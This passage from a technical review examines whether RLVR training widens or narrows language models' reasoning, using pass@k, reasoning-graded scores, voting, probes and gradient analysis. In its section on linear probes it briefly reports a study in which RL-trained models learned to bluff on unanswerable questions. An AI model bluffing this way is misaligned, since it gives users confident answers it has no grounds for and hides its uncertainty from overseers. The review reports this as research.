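Yue and colleagues used this reasoning in the base model's favour. The AceReason-Nemotron paper had reported four AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved and its starting model failed in 64 runs. Yue and colleagues sampled more from the starting model and found correct answers to three of the problems within 1,024 runs and to the fourth after 5,120. Trained models should be given the same allowance, because one that seems to have lost the ability to solve a problem after 128 runs might still solve it after 5,000.

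Decoding settings can also exaggerate the loss. Suppose the base model uses one method with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. At temperature 0.6, the trained model's probability of using the second method falls to 2.5%. Top-p of 0.95 then removes that method, so it would never appear in any number of runs, even though its probability before these settings are applied is still 10%. Under the same settings, the base model would use it about 20% of the time. Decoding settings can't explain the whole loss, because Yue and colleagues found that raising the trained model's temperature closed only part of the gap.

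A user who has to rely on voting may be better off with the trained model even if it can solve fewer problems, as in *Echo Chamber*, where maj@64 rose while pass@64 fell. A user with a checker, such as a set of tests for a program, can take advantage of the base model's wider coverage, but this may take a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues measured an average of 13,613 tokens per run on AIME 2024 for the starting model that took 5,120 runs to solve one problem. At that length, the one correct answer took about 70 million tokens. Wide coverage is probably more useful to developers, who have checkers during training and get no signal from a problem that the model never solves.

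The dispute over whether an ability was "already there" is partly about how rarely a model can succeed and still be said to have the ability. In a version of graph colouring with 20 points, ProRL's starting model solved almost no puzzles on one try but 90% within 4,096 tries, while ProRL solved 88% on one try. That improvement could be called either sharpening or a new ability. Yue and colleagues judge by whether training could have found the solution. Training that draws millions of samples can find solutions with a success rate of one in 10,000 or 100,000, but not one in 10 billion. They don't claim that RLVR can never take a model beyond its base, and they say that larger models and more training data might change the result. When they wrote this, they were comparing DeepSeek-R1-Zero with its base model, DeepSeek-V3, which would test the view at a scale far above the 32 billion parameters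 of their largest experiment.

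## The view that training adds correct reasoning

Researchers who reject the sharpening view mostly accept that base models catch up with trained ones on pass@k in mathematics, but they doubt that pass@k measures reasoning there. They argue that a base model given hundreds of tries often reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, and that RLVR teaches it to reason correctly. Pass@k would miss this improvement because it checks only the final answer. Some also claim that long training on unfamiliar tasks lets a model solve problems that its base model can't solve in any practical number of tries.

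### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Suppose a base model cannot solve a certain problem, but its faulty attempts end in the correct number 2% of the time. Its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98^256, or 0.994. Suppose the trained model never guesses and solves the problem properly in 1% of runs. Its pass@256 is 0.924, so the base model scores higher even though it cannot solve the problem.

Faulty solutions can plausibly reach the right AIME answer 2% of the time, even though a blind guess has a chance of one in 1,000, because they still use the numbers in the question and their errors can cancel. In the 2025 preprint of their paper, Wen and colleagues give an example from AIME 2024 about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the rhombus was a square, then put the crossing point on the hyperbola instead of at the origin, and still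 got the correct answer, 480. On a tetrahedron problem, the same model set up a determinant with several wrong entries, never evaluated it, and gave the right answer, 104. It may have memorized that answer in pretraining, which would inflate pass@k in the same way as a guess.

### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter score, called CoT-Pass@K, in the published version of the paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A run counts only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. The score uses the same estimator as pass@k, but replaces the number of right answers with the number of runs that meet both conditions. In the example above, the base model's CoT-Pass@256 would be 0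 and the trained model's would still be 0.924.

No program can check free-form mathematical reasoning, so Wen and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the judge. It has 8 billion parameters and was distilled from a larger DeepSeek reasoning model. They prompted it to look for missing steps and errors in calculation, logic and concepts, then answer yes or no. It judged each solution three times, and they reported the score under three rules, which required at least one, most or all of the judgements to be favourable.

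If the judge wrongly approved a faulty solution 10% of the time, and its three judgements were independent, the strictest rule would let through 0.1% of faulty solutions and the loosest 27%. But the judgements aren't independent, because the same model reads the same text each time and will probably miss an error again if it has missed it once.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@K, as in Yue and colleagues' tests, but the trained model stayed ahead under CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ended, so the base model couldn't have memorised the answers.

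Results on the other three benchmarks gave the view less support. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the two models ended up with similar scores. Wen and colleagues suggest that the problems were easy enough for the base model to solve or were in its pretraining data. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement, and they attribute this to the benchmark's many physics questions and free-form answers, which the training had not covered. These explanations are reasonable, but they were proposed after the results were known. The clear gap was also found with only one pair of models, on 60 AIME problems.

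The judge could also be biased against the base model, because its instructions treat a missing step as an error even though a terse solution can be sound. To check for this, Wen and colleagues read solutions by hand on problems where a model had a small positive pass@K but a CoT-Pass@K of zero. They agreed that the critical errors the judge had found justified rejecting the solutions.

### The manual checks on the other side

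Yue and colleagues anticipated the guessing objection. They read every solution that ended in the right answer for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of runs, where guessing would matter most. The table shows how many of these problems had at least one valid chain of thought.

| Test | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after removing guessable problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
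| Mathematics with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

For AIME 2024, the researchers first had the 7-billion-parameter base model answer without any reasoning. They removed problems that it got right in some attempts but fewer than about 5%, which left 18 of the 30. The base model had solved seven of the remaining hard problems, but they left out one solution because it skipped too many steps for them to judge whether it was valid.

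The base model's rare successes in this sample were therefore mostly genuine, and lucky answers helped the trained model about as much as the base model. The pass@k curves on the 18 remaining problems also kept the same pattern. But the filter had already removed the problems where guessing was most likely, so the AIME check can't show how much guessing inflates the score on the full set.

The two groups also studied different models. Yue and colleagues read solutions by 7-billion-parameter models on AIME, while Wen and colleagues' judge graded a 32-billion-parameter pair with much stronger training. Both results could be right if a base model has a valid solution to most of the problems it solves and a well-trained model has valid solutions to more.

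### Code, where guessing rarely works

Lucky guesses are so rare in programming that both sides accept pass@k as a measure there. Yue and colleagues found that the pass@k curves still cross in code, as they do in mathematics, so guessing can't fully explain the base models' lead.

Wen and colleagues got a different result with other models. They compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on six versions of LiveCodeBench with up to 1,024 runs per problem, and the trained model kept its lead on most of them. Skywork-OR1, trained from the same starting model, also stayed ahead on the newest version, where at large K it led only on the medium and hard problems.

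Differences in training data and methods may explain the disagreement better than the use of a distilled starting model. Both trained models started from a distilled model that already wrote long solutions, but DeepCoder, one of the models in Yue and colleagues' code tests, also started from a distilled model. The advantage may also be specific to code, since AceReason-Nemotron-7B lost more questions than it gained in Wu and colleagues' counts across several fields.

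### Why a reward for answers could improve reasoning

The verifier checks only the final answer, so it isn't obvious why training should improve the steps before it. Wen and colleagues offer a proof that it does, under certain assumptions. Let p be the probability that a run's reasoning is correct, α the probability that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the probability that incorrect reasoning does. The average reward is then pα + (1 − p)β. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward, the expected GRPO advantages are

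correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

incorrect reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

If runs with correct reasoning are more likely than other runs to reach the correct answer (α > β), they have a positive advantage on average and the other runs have a negative one. Each update should therefore raise p, the share of runs with correct reasoning. With p = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, the average advantages are +2.24 for runs with correct reasoning and −0.25 for the others.

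Besides α > β, the proof assumes that the group of runs includes both right and wrong answers and is large enough to give stable averages. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α > β can fail if pretraining has left the model with a bias that happens to produce right answers. Individual faulty runs can also differ from the average. In the example, a third of the right answers come from faulty reasoning, and each of those runs receives an advantage of +2.53, the same as a sound run with a right answer. Training would therefore reinforce a particular shortcut that usually works, even while it discouraged faulty reasoning in general.

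Their own training run, which followed the published DAPO recipe, shows both effects. The judge accepted the reasoning behind a growing share of right answers, and CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved within the first 20 steps. After 400 steps, nearly every attempt at most of the training questions reached the right answer, but on the median such question the judge accepted the reasoning in only about 70% of those attempts. Once every attempt in a group reaches the right answer, they all earn the same reward, so GRPO has no signal left to correct the other 30%.

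The theorem is compatible with sharpening. If p starts at zero, there is no correct reasoning to reinforce, and if training raises p from 0.001 to 0.5, it has made reasoning that the base model could already produce more likely. The proof covers only the training questions. Wen and colleagues report the improvement on new questions too, but say they can't derive it.

Wen and colleagues also tested the quality of the reasoning by fine-tuning fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B on solutions sampled at different stages of training. Solutions from later stages produced better models, and a copy trained on DAPO-Qwen-32B's solutions nearly matched that model's single-try accuracy. Even solutions in which the judge had found errors became more useful for fine-tuning as training went on. The researchers conclude that such solutions can't be sampled directly from the base model. The experiment doesn't support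 so strong a claim, because a model that had only been sharpened would also pass on its higher accuracy to a copy trained on its outputs.

### Longer training on less familiar tasks

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, make the stronger claim that RLVR can teach a model to solve problems its starting model cannot. They suspected that earlier experiments had trained on a single field, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the model could explore. So they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. Like DeepSeek, they penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself and periodically replaced that copy with the current model.

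On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed at every number of tries tested. The gains tended to be largest where the starting model had been weak. Pass@k fell on other tasks, including some in mathematics.

A model that fails at every tested k may still be able to solve the problem. The starting model solved some of the boxnet planning puzzles when Wu and colleagues gave it thousands of tries. The trained model was still ahead, so its advantage was real, but the advantage was in how often it succeeded. In Wu and colleagues' wider count, prolonged training with ProRL lost solutions to more questions than it gained.

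### A learning signal for problems with no correct run

A problem on which every run fails gives GRPO nothing to learn from, however long the training lasts. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, try to overcome this with help from a teacher model. Their method has three stages, and they repeat it three times:

1. Sample up to 256 runs on each training problem and sort the problems by how many runs the model needs for its first success. Problems that take 33 to 256 runs form the "Frontier" group, and those that the model never solves form the "Beyond" group.
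2. Have the teacher write solutions to between 20 and 43 problems from these two groups, and fine-tune the model on them.
3. Run ordinary GRPO on a range of difficulties chosen to include hard problems but also enough solvable ones to provide a reward.

The teacher's solutions only need to make success possible. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from zero to 1%, a group of 16 runs will contain at least one correct run about 15% of the time, and GRPO can then reinforce the correct reasoning.

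Cai and colleagues tried this on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared the results with ordinary RLVR. The table shows pass@256 percentages on the two AIME sets, where each problem counts for 3.3 percentage points.

| Starting model | AIME 2024: base | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum | AIME 2025: base | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.7 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 63.3 |
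| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 26.7 | 52.2 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 12.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.3 | 36.7 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 16.7 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 16.7 |

Averaged over these sets and MATH500, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases across the five models, the starting model failed to solve a test problem in 256 runs. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these and failed on 38 that the starting models had solved, whereas Wu and colleagues found that ordinary training lost more problems than it gained.

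Some of Cai and colleagues' measurements look unreliable. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge AIME solutions, scored 0.0% on AIME 2024 with one try, both before and after the training. Cai and colleagues don't explain this. The cause might be a limit on response length or a problem in reading the answers. If so, part of the gain at large k could come from learning to finish in time or to use the right format. Their tables also contain some conflicting single-try scores, such as 63.9% and 46.1% for the curriculum-trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500.

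Even if the gains are accurate, the training began with a teacher's solutions, and fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can widen coverage without reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues did not report results for a model trained on the teacher's solutions without GRPO, so it is unclear how much GRPO contributed. The experiment is better evidence that the narrowing is avoidable than that a reward alone can produce new reasoning.

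### Requiring more than one success

Pass@k gives a model full credit for a problem that it solves once in k runs. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi and colleagues (2025) propose a measure called Cover@τ, which counts a problem only if at least a share τ of the model's runs is correct. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) writes it as

C(τ) = Pr[p(x) ≥ τ]

where p(x) is the model's success probability on a randomly chosen problem x. Take the earlier pair of models, in which the base model solved an easy problem 30% of the time and a hard one 3% of the time, and the trained model solved the easy one 90% of the time and the hard one never. At τ = 0.01 the base model covers both problems and the trained model covers one. At τ = 0.1 they cover one each, and at τ = 0.5 only the trained model covers any.

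Pass@k is a weighted average of these values over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) C(τ) dτ

With k = 1, every threshold has the same weight. With k = 256, thresholds below 0.01 have 92% of the weight, so the score depends almost entirely on problems that a model may solve very rarely. Dragoi and colleagues therefore consider pass@k prone to rewarding lucky hits. They also found that the ranking of RLVR methods changed with τ.

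Requiring a minimum share of correct runs removes many lucky guesses without a judge. The 2% guesser from the first example counts at τ = 0.01 but not at τ = 0.05. But the estimate needs enough runs. With 16 runs, one success is enough to meet a threshold of 0.05, which makes the measure identical to pass@16, and two are enough for 0.10. At τ = 0.05, Cover@τ also discards a sound solution that appears in only 2% of runs. Like pass@k, it checks only final answers, although Dragoi and colleagues note that it could be combined with a check of the reasoning.

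### What still divides the two camps

Yue and colleagues saw coverage fall as they trained for longer, while Liu and colleagues attribute their model's new successes to longer training. The two results are hard to compare because the training data also differed. Yue and colleagues kept reusing one small set of mathematics problems, whereas Liu and colleagues' ProRL used a broad mixture of tasks. More steps probably help only if the model keeps getting problems it can still learn from.

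RLVR's gains at large k also depend on how familiar the task is to the starting model. They have been clearest on puzzles that the model handled badly and on contest problems too recent for it to have memorised. On older mathematics tests, base models already solve most problems within a few hundred tries, so RLVR has little room to improve on them. The Minerva result suggests that the training must also cover the right kind of task.

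Part of the dispute is about which k should count, and so how rarely a model can succeed and still be said to have an ability. Agreeing on the data wouldn't settle this. Cover@τ makes the choice explicit as a threshold but doesn't determine what the threshold should be.

The evidence from the largest current models is also inconclusive. Most open studies of RLVR stop at 32 billion parameters because of the cost, and the developers of larger models generally don't publish pass@k results for their base models. Recent mathematics results show what the finished systems can do, but without the base models' scores at large k, outsiders can't tell how much of that ability existed before RLVR, or whether the training also made some solutions harder to find.

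## The case that agreement across runs reflects a firmer view

A model could become much more consistent in its answers after RLVR even if it solves exactly the same problems as before. The firmer-view explanation is that runs agree after training because many lines of reasoning now lead the model to the same answer. This explanation is an inference from research on voting, RLVR and models' internal activity, and no single group of researchers has defended it outright.

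### Why agreement can be evidence

Researchers relied on agreement between runs before RLVR became common. In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over sampled runs. The maj@k metric measures the accuracy of that vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% on GSM8K's grade-school math problems with a single chain of reasoning and 74.4% with a vote over 40 runs.

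Voting helps because different lines of reasoning can reach the same right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. The table uses the earlier example of a model that gives the right answer with probability 0.4. It shows how likely an answer is to be right when every run in a small group agrees on it, depending on how the wrong answers are distributed.

| Runs, all agreeing | Wrong runs split evenly among six answers | Wrong runs all give one answer |
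|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 91% | 23% |
| 5 | 99% | 12% |

Agreement is strong evidence of a right answer in the middle column but evidence of a wrong one in the last column. The argument that agreement reflects a firmer view therefore holds only if errors stay spread across different wrong answers after training.

Farquhar and colleagues extended the idea in 2024 to answers written as sentences. Their measure, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers that mean the same thing and computes the entropy over the groups. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" fall into one group, so the difference in wording doesn't raise the entropy. When the answers are numbers, each distinct number forms its own group, and semantic entropy equals answer entropy. The method is meant to catch errors that vary from run to run, and it misses mistakes the model makes every time.

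Agreement across runs is still a sign of accuracy in some models trained by reinforcement learning. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested four models as agents on 200 tasks. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all five runs on 48% of the tasks, and 90.2% of those answers were right. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, whereas a majority vote over three runs added at most 2 points. But the models were consistently wrong on 5.5% to 10% of tasks. OpenAI has not released GPT-5's base model, so outsiders can't tell whether training strengthened the link between agreement and accuracy.

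*RESTRAIN* (2025) reports a similar link in Qwen3-4B-Base after 510 steps of reinforcement learning in which the model's own votes replaced an answer key. The accuracy of the most frequent answer fell almost linearly as it received fewer votes. This kind of training could easily have produced large majorities for wrong answers too, so the link's persistence somewhat supports the account, although the method isn't RLVR.

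The link between agreement and accuracy can fail on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), small models answered the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting across runs made a right answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for a Qwen model and 65.7% for a Llama model. The Llama model's accuracy was close to chance, and its accuracy was not higher when its runs agreed more. The questions are multiple choice, so there are few wrong options and wrong answers are more likely to match.

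### Settling on an answer the model already favoured

*DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning raised maj@k but not pass@k, which fits the firm-view account well. Shao and colleagues described the trained model's output distribution as more robust, because random sampling was less likely to make a wrong answer the most common one.

Training can make a majority vote more accurate without changing which answer the model gives most often. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one with a probability of 0.55. A vote over 63 runs then picks the right answer about 79% of the time. If training raises the probability to 0.70, the vote picks it more than 99.9% of the time. Pass@63, the chance that at least one of the 63 runs is right, is practically 1 in both cases.

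The same process lowers the vote's accuracy where the model favours a wrong answer. If the right answer's probability falls from 0.45 to 0.30, the vote's accuracy drops from about 21% to almost nothing. Strengthening the model's existing preferences therefore raises average maj@k only if the right answer leads on more of the close questions than it trails on. The effect also fades as k grows, because with enough votes the leading answer wins however small its lead. A gain that persists at very large k must come from questions on which training has changed the leading answer from wrong to right, rather than only strengthened it.

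Few later papers report maj@k both before and after RLVR. In *Echo Chamber*, maj@64 rose and pass@64 fell slightly, this time with verifiable rewards and very small models. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compares majority answers on the same 256 prompts from Qwen3-4B-Base and a checkpoint 20 steps into training. Among prompts with both right and wrong runs, the number with a right majority stayed at 84, while the number with a wrong majority rose from 41 to 81.

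These counts leave out prompts on which every run was right or every run was wrong, so they are weaker evidence against the firm-view account than they seem. There were 131 such prompts at the start and 91 at step 20. A prompt that goes from no right runs to a few joins the wrong-majority group, even though the model has improved on it. Improvement can also shrink the right-majority group, because a prompt drops out when it goes from mostly right to always right. The figures don't show how many prompts moved in each way.

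Results on individual problems give clearer evidence that models settle on answers they previously reached only some of the time. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the base model had solved each at least once in 64 samples. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct runs. On one set of training prompts, GRPO reached 77.8%, 10.9 points higher than fine-tuning, and the model reliably solved problems that the base model had solved only occasionally. Fine-tuning on correct runs left accuracy under greedy decoding unchanged. One possible reason for the difference is that GRPO also makes wrong runs less likely, which directly reduces the probability of competing answers.

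Some of the added agreement may come from better formatting. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also tracked internal features of the model and found that about 86% of their total strengthening happened within the first 50 steps, when the model was mainly learning the required format. Consider a base model that always reaches the same answer but writes it unreadably in 30% of runs. A program that counts unreadable answers as matching nothing will measure an agreement rate of 0.49 between pairs of runs. Training that fixed only the format would raise the rate to 1.

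### Looking for the answer inside the model

If training produces a firmer view, that view may leave a trace in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Researchers look for such traces with a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. They fit the weights on runs marked right or wrong and test the probe on new runs. A common measure of the probe's accuracy is AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong run as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every wrong run above every right one scores 1.

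In *Probing the Origins of Reasoning Performance* (2026), Rahman, Gurugubelli and colleagues compared models trained on mathematical problems by reinforcement learning with models trained by supervised fine-tuning. Linear probes tended to predict whether an answer was correct more accurately in the reinforcement-learning models. When the researchers replaced the output of individual layers with its average, deeper layers caused more damage in the reinforcement-learning models, while all layers mattered about equally in the supervised models. They conclude that reinforcement learning fundamentally restructures how models represent reasoning problems.

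This probe result is the most direct internal evidence for a firmer view, but it compares RLVR with supervised fine-tuning rather than a model before and after RLVR. Supervised fine-tuning might have blurred a signal that was already clear in the base model. Probe accuracy also needs a baseline, because a probe that always predicts "right" scores 90% on a model that is right 90% of the time.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, found a smaller change when they traced which attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) were active during reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning added many new heads, most of which stayed active. GRPO activated relatively few, dropped those that did not keep contributing to reward, and mainly reused existing pathways. Both findings can be true if small changes made an existing signal easier to read.

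In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied 13 training checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2. They planted an arithmetic error in an early step of a correct GSM8K solution, let the model write the rest, and tested whether a probe could detect the error from the hidden states at a later step. For one type of error, the probe's AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across the checkpoints, a range smaller than the measurement uncertainty. Results for two other types were equally flat. A probe trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones reached 0.93 at the final answer token but was close to chance during the reasoning.

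Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changes a model's output but not its internal representation of errors. This is evidence against the idea that training makes a model better at noticing its own mistakes. It is weaker evidence against the idea that training makes a model commit more firmly to one answer, since that change could well appear at the answer token, as could collapsed sampling. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, and the first checkpoint came after 200 steps. If this model changed as early as the one in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, most of the internal change had already happened by then.

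Several studies suggest that any view a reasoning model has forms while it reasons. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) found that post-training brought only limited improvement in the hidden states before the first token of a response, but the states at the end correlated strongly with correctness. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026), correct and incorrect runs of a reasoning model diverged near the end, while those of a non-reasoning model stayed close throughout. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) also found that correctness became easier to detect as a run progressed, in a task where the model searches for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target.

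The findings in *Right Makes Might* (2026) most closely match the firm-view account. In models trained by reinforcement learning, the hidden states of correct runs differed widely during the reasoning, then converged just before the answer, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same direction. The paper attributes the earlier differences to diverse reasoning strategies, but they could also reflect different wording of a single method. And any runs about to write the same number may have similar hidden states, even if the number is wrong.

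### What a linear probe does and does not show

A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the hidden states can extract information about correctness, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this gap between having information and using it with Qwen2.5-3B. Their probe detected wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for agreement across five runs and 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. On a five-point scale, the model rated its confidence at 4.87 on average for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

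The probe was much less useful for choosing between runs on the same question. When Yuan and colleagues used it to pick one of 12 solutions, 62% of its choices were right, compared with 75% for a majority vote. Part of its success in the first test probably came from recognising hard questions, which helps little in judging the answer from a particular run. In several ordinary models, wrong runs received higher error scores than right runs on the same question. This pattern did not appear in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, though only 14 questions had both right and wrong runs. That result is also weak evidence about RLVR either way, because DeepSeek made the model by distillation, although Yuan and colleagues call it RL-trained.

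They also tried to improve the reasoning by changing the hidden states directly. Subtracting the "error" direction helped by at most 4 points, and mixing the states equally with those from a correct run reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy to zero. They concluded that the signal reflects how well the computation is going but has no causal role. The mixing test alone can't establish this, because activations from a different text could disrupt far more than the signal.

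Using hidden states to select runs has improved results in other work. *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2026) compares the change in a model's hidden states over a run with the average change in known right and wrong runs. With a vote over 64 runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% on AIME 2024. Ranking runs by this comparison and voting among the top 16 raised the score to 70.0%, or four more problems out of 30.

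A weak probe result may reflect the limits of the probe rather than a lack of information in the model. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its hidden states. A linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, but an attention probe, which can weigh information from many tokens, was right 87.98% of the time. An attention probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, so the successful one was probably reading information already in the hidden states rather than working out the answer itself.

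Probes can also keep working when a model's outputs have become misleading. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied training on a mix of questions with and without derivable answers. The researchers fitted a probe on the base model to separate the two kinds, then applied it unchanged after training. In ten training runs that ended with the model bluffing on underivable questions, the probe still separated them with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. Better probe scores after RLVR would therefore not show that agreement expresses a firm view, because the model's answers may not reflect the signal the probe detects.

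### What the firm-view account must predict

Tests under changed conditions are a better way to judge whether a model holds a firm view. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that RLVR's objective adds up rewards for separate outputs and never compares a model's answers to related questions, though they allow that broader consistency may still emerge. If RLVR produces firm views, it does so as a side effect, and high agreement on one fixed prompt can't confirm that it has.

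If a model's answer is firm, the model should usually reach it even when made to reason differently, for example by using algebra where it normally counts cases. *Beyond Accuracy* offers indirect support. Giving models step-by-step plans written by people lowered their scores on the hardest benchmarks, but models tuned by reinforcement learning lost much less than base or supervised models. A model could also avoid the loss by ignoring the plan, so a proper test would check that it had followed the new reasoning and then compare its answers with those it usually gives.

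Raising the sampling temperature makes rare reasoning paths more common without changing the prompt. For example, if the trained model takes its usual path at a single fork with probability 0.99 at temperature 1, that probability falls to 0.91 at temperature 2, so the alternative appears in 9% of runs instead of 1%. Agreement remains perfect if both paths end in the same answer, but if they don't, the chance that two runs agree falls from 0.98 to 0.83. Real runs have many such forks, and high temperatures also cause random errors, so some decline is likely even for a firm answer.

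The answer should also stay the same when the question is reworded. *LUMOS* (2026) offers a hint of this, reporting that a 32-billion-parameter RLVR model scored 87.64% on GSM8K and 83.37% on GSM-Symbolic, which varies details such as the numbers in similar problems.

Finally, runs should agree less on questions the model gets wrong. Even after training, two wrong runs should seldom give the same answer, and agreement should remain a calibrated measure of confidence. A fair test needs questions on which accuracy is similar before and after RLVR.

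## The case that agreement is a by-product of how the reward is optimised

RLVR could make a model's runs agree more without giving the model any better grounds for its answers. Each update moves probability between responses, and the usual way of computing the updates favours correct responses that were already common. On this account, that bias causes much of the growth in agreement.

### The reward does not choose between correct solutions

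For a single question, the RLVR objective J is the total probability that the model gives to correct responses. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that any model with all its probability on correct responses maximises this objective, however it divides that probability among them, because J then equals 1 and can't go higher. For example, if three models always add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 correctly, J is 1 for all of them, even if one always pairs the numbers off, another always uses the formula, and the third uses each method half the time.

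Ma and colleagues make a stronger claim in explaining why RLVR makes models overconfident. They state in Proposition 4.1 that, without an added entropy term, every optimal model assigns probability 1 to a single correct response. Their proof treats training as a linear programme, in which the objective and constraints are linear. Such a problem always has an optimum at a corner of the permitted region, and a corner here is a model that gives the same response every time.

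But that theorem only guarantees that some optimum lies at a corner. If two corners both score 1, so does every mixture of them. The proposition therefore holds only for questions with exactly one correct response. Almost every mathematics question has many, if only because the same solution can be worded in different ways.

The proposition isn't true in general, so the objective alone doesn't explain the narrowing. The explanation has to come from the learning dynamics, that is, how training moves the model from its starting point towards one optimum rather than another.

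### Why the more common correct solution gains

The simplest model of these dynamics treats each whole response as one option in a softmax. Response i has a score z_i, called a logit, a probability π_i and a reward r_i of 1 or 0, so J = Σ π_i r_i. Differentiating J with respect to one logit gives

∂J/∂z_i = π_i(r_i − J)

A gradient step moves each logit in proportion to this quantity. The factor π_i appears because changing the logit of a common response affects the average reward more than changing the logit of a rare one.

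Now take two correct responses, A and B, which reach the answer by different paths. Because the softmax divides both by the same total, log(π_A/π_B) is simply z_A − z_B. One step of unit size therefore changes this log-ratio by

(π_A − π_B)(1 − J)

If π_A = 0.3, π_B = 0.1 and J = 0.4, the log of the ratio π_A/π_B rises by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A goes from 3 times as likely as B to 3.38 times as likely, although the verifier gave them the same reward.

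The next table continues this example, using the exact gradient and very small steps. A and B give the same final answer, and the table adds two wrong responses, C and D, which give different answers and start with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. The last column is the entropy over the four responses.

| Accuracy (J) | A, right | B, right | C, wrong | D, wrong | Agreement rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
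| 0.40 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.36 | 1.28 |
| 0.60 | 0.489 | 0.111 | 0.249 | 0.151 | 0.44 | 1.23 |
| 0.90 | 0.833 | 0.068 | 0.056 | 0.044 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.973 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.15 |

B's probability rises slightly at first, because the wrong responses are losing probability, and then falls as A's keeps rising. If training continued indefinitely, B's probability would approach 0 as A's approached 1. In Yue and colleagues' training run, too, most of the gain in single-try accuracy on new problems came before most of the loss at 256 tries.

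In this example, the model learns from the verifier that A and B are both right, and most of the rise in agreement follows from that. The verifier gives no reason to prefer A to B, yet A's share of the correct runs still grows from 75% to 98%. By the end, hardly any correct runs reach the answer by the second path, B, so the extra agreement comes with less independent support.

### What sampling adds

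In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few runs. A path with a probability of 0.1 is missing from 43% of groups of eight runs (0.9^8 = 0.43), while one with a probability of 0.3 is missing from only 6%. When a group contains A but not B, the update reinforces A and provides no direct support for B.

Lochab and colleagues derive the same tendency for GRPO. If A⁺ is the advantage of a correct run, K the number of runs in a group and η the learning rate, they give the expected change in the log-ratio as

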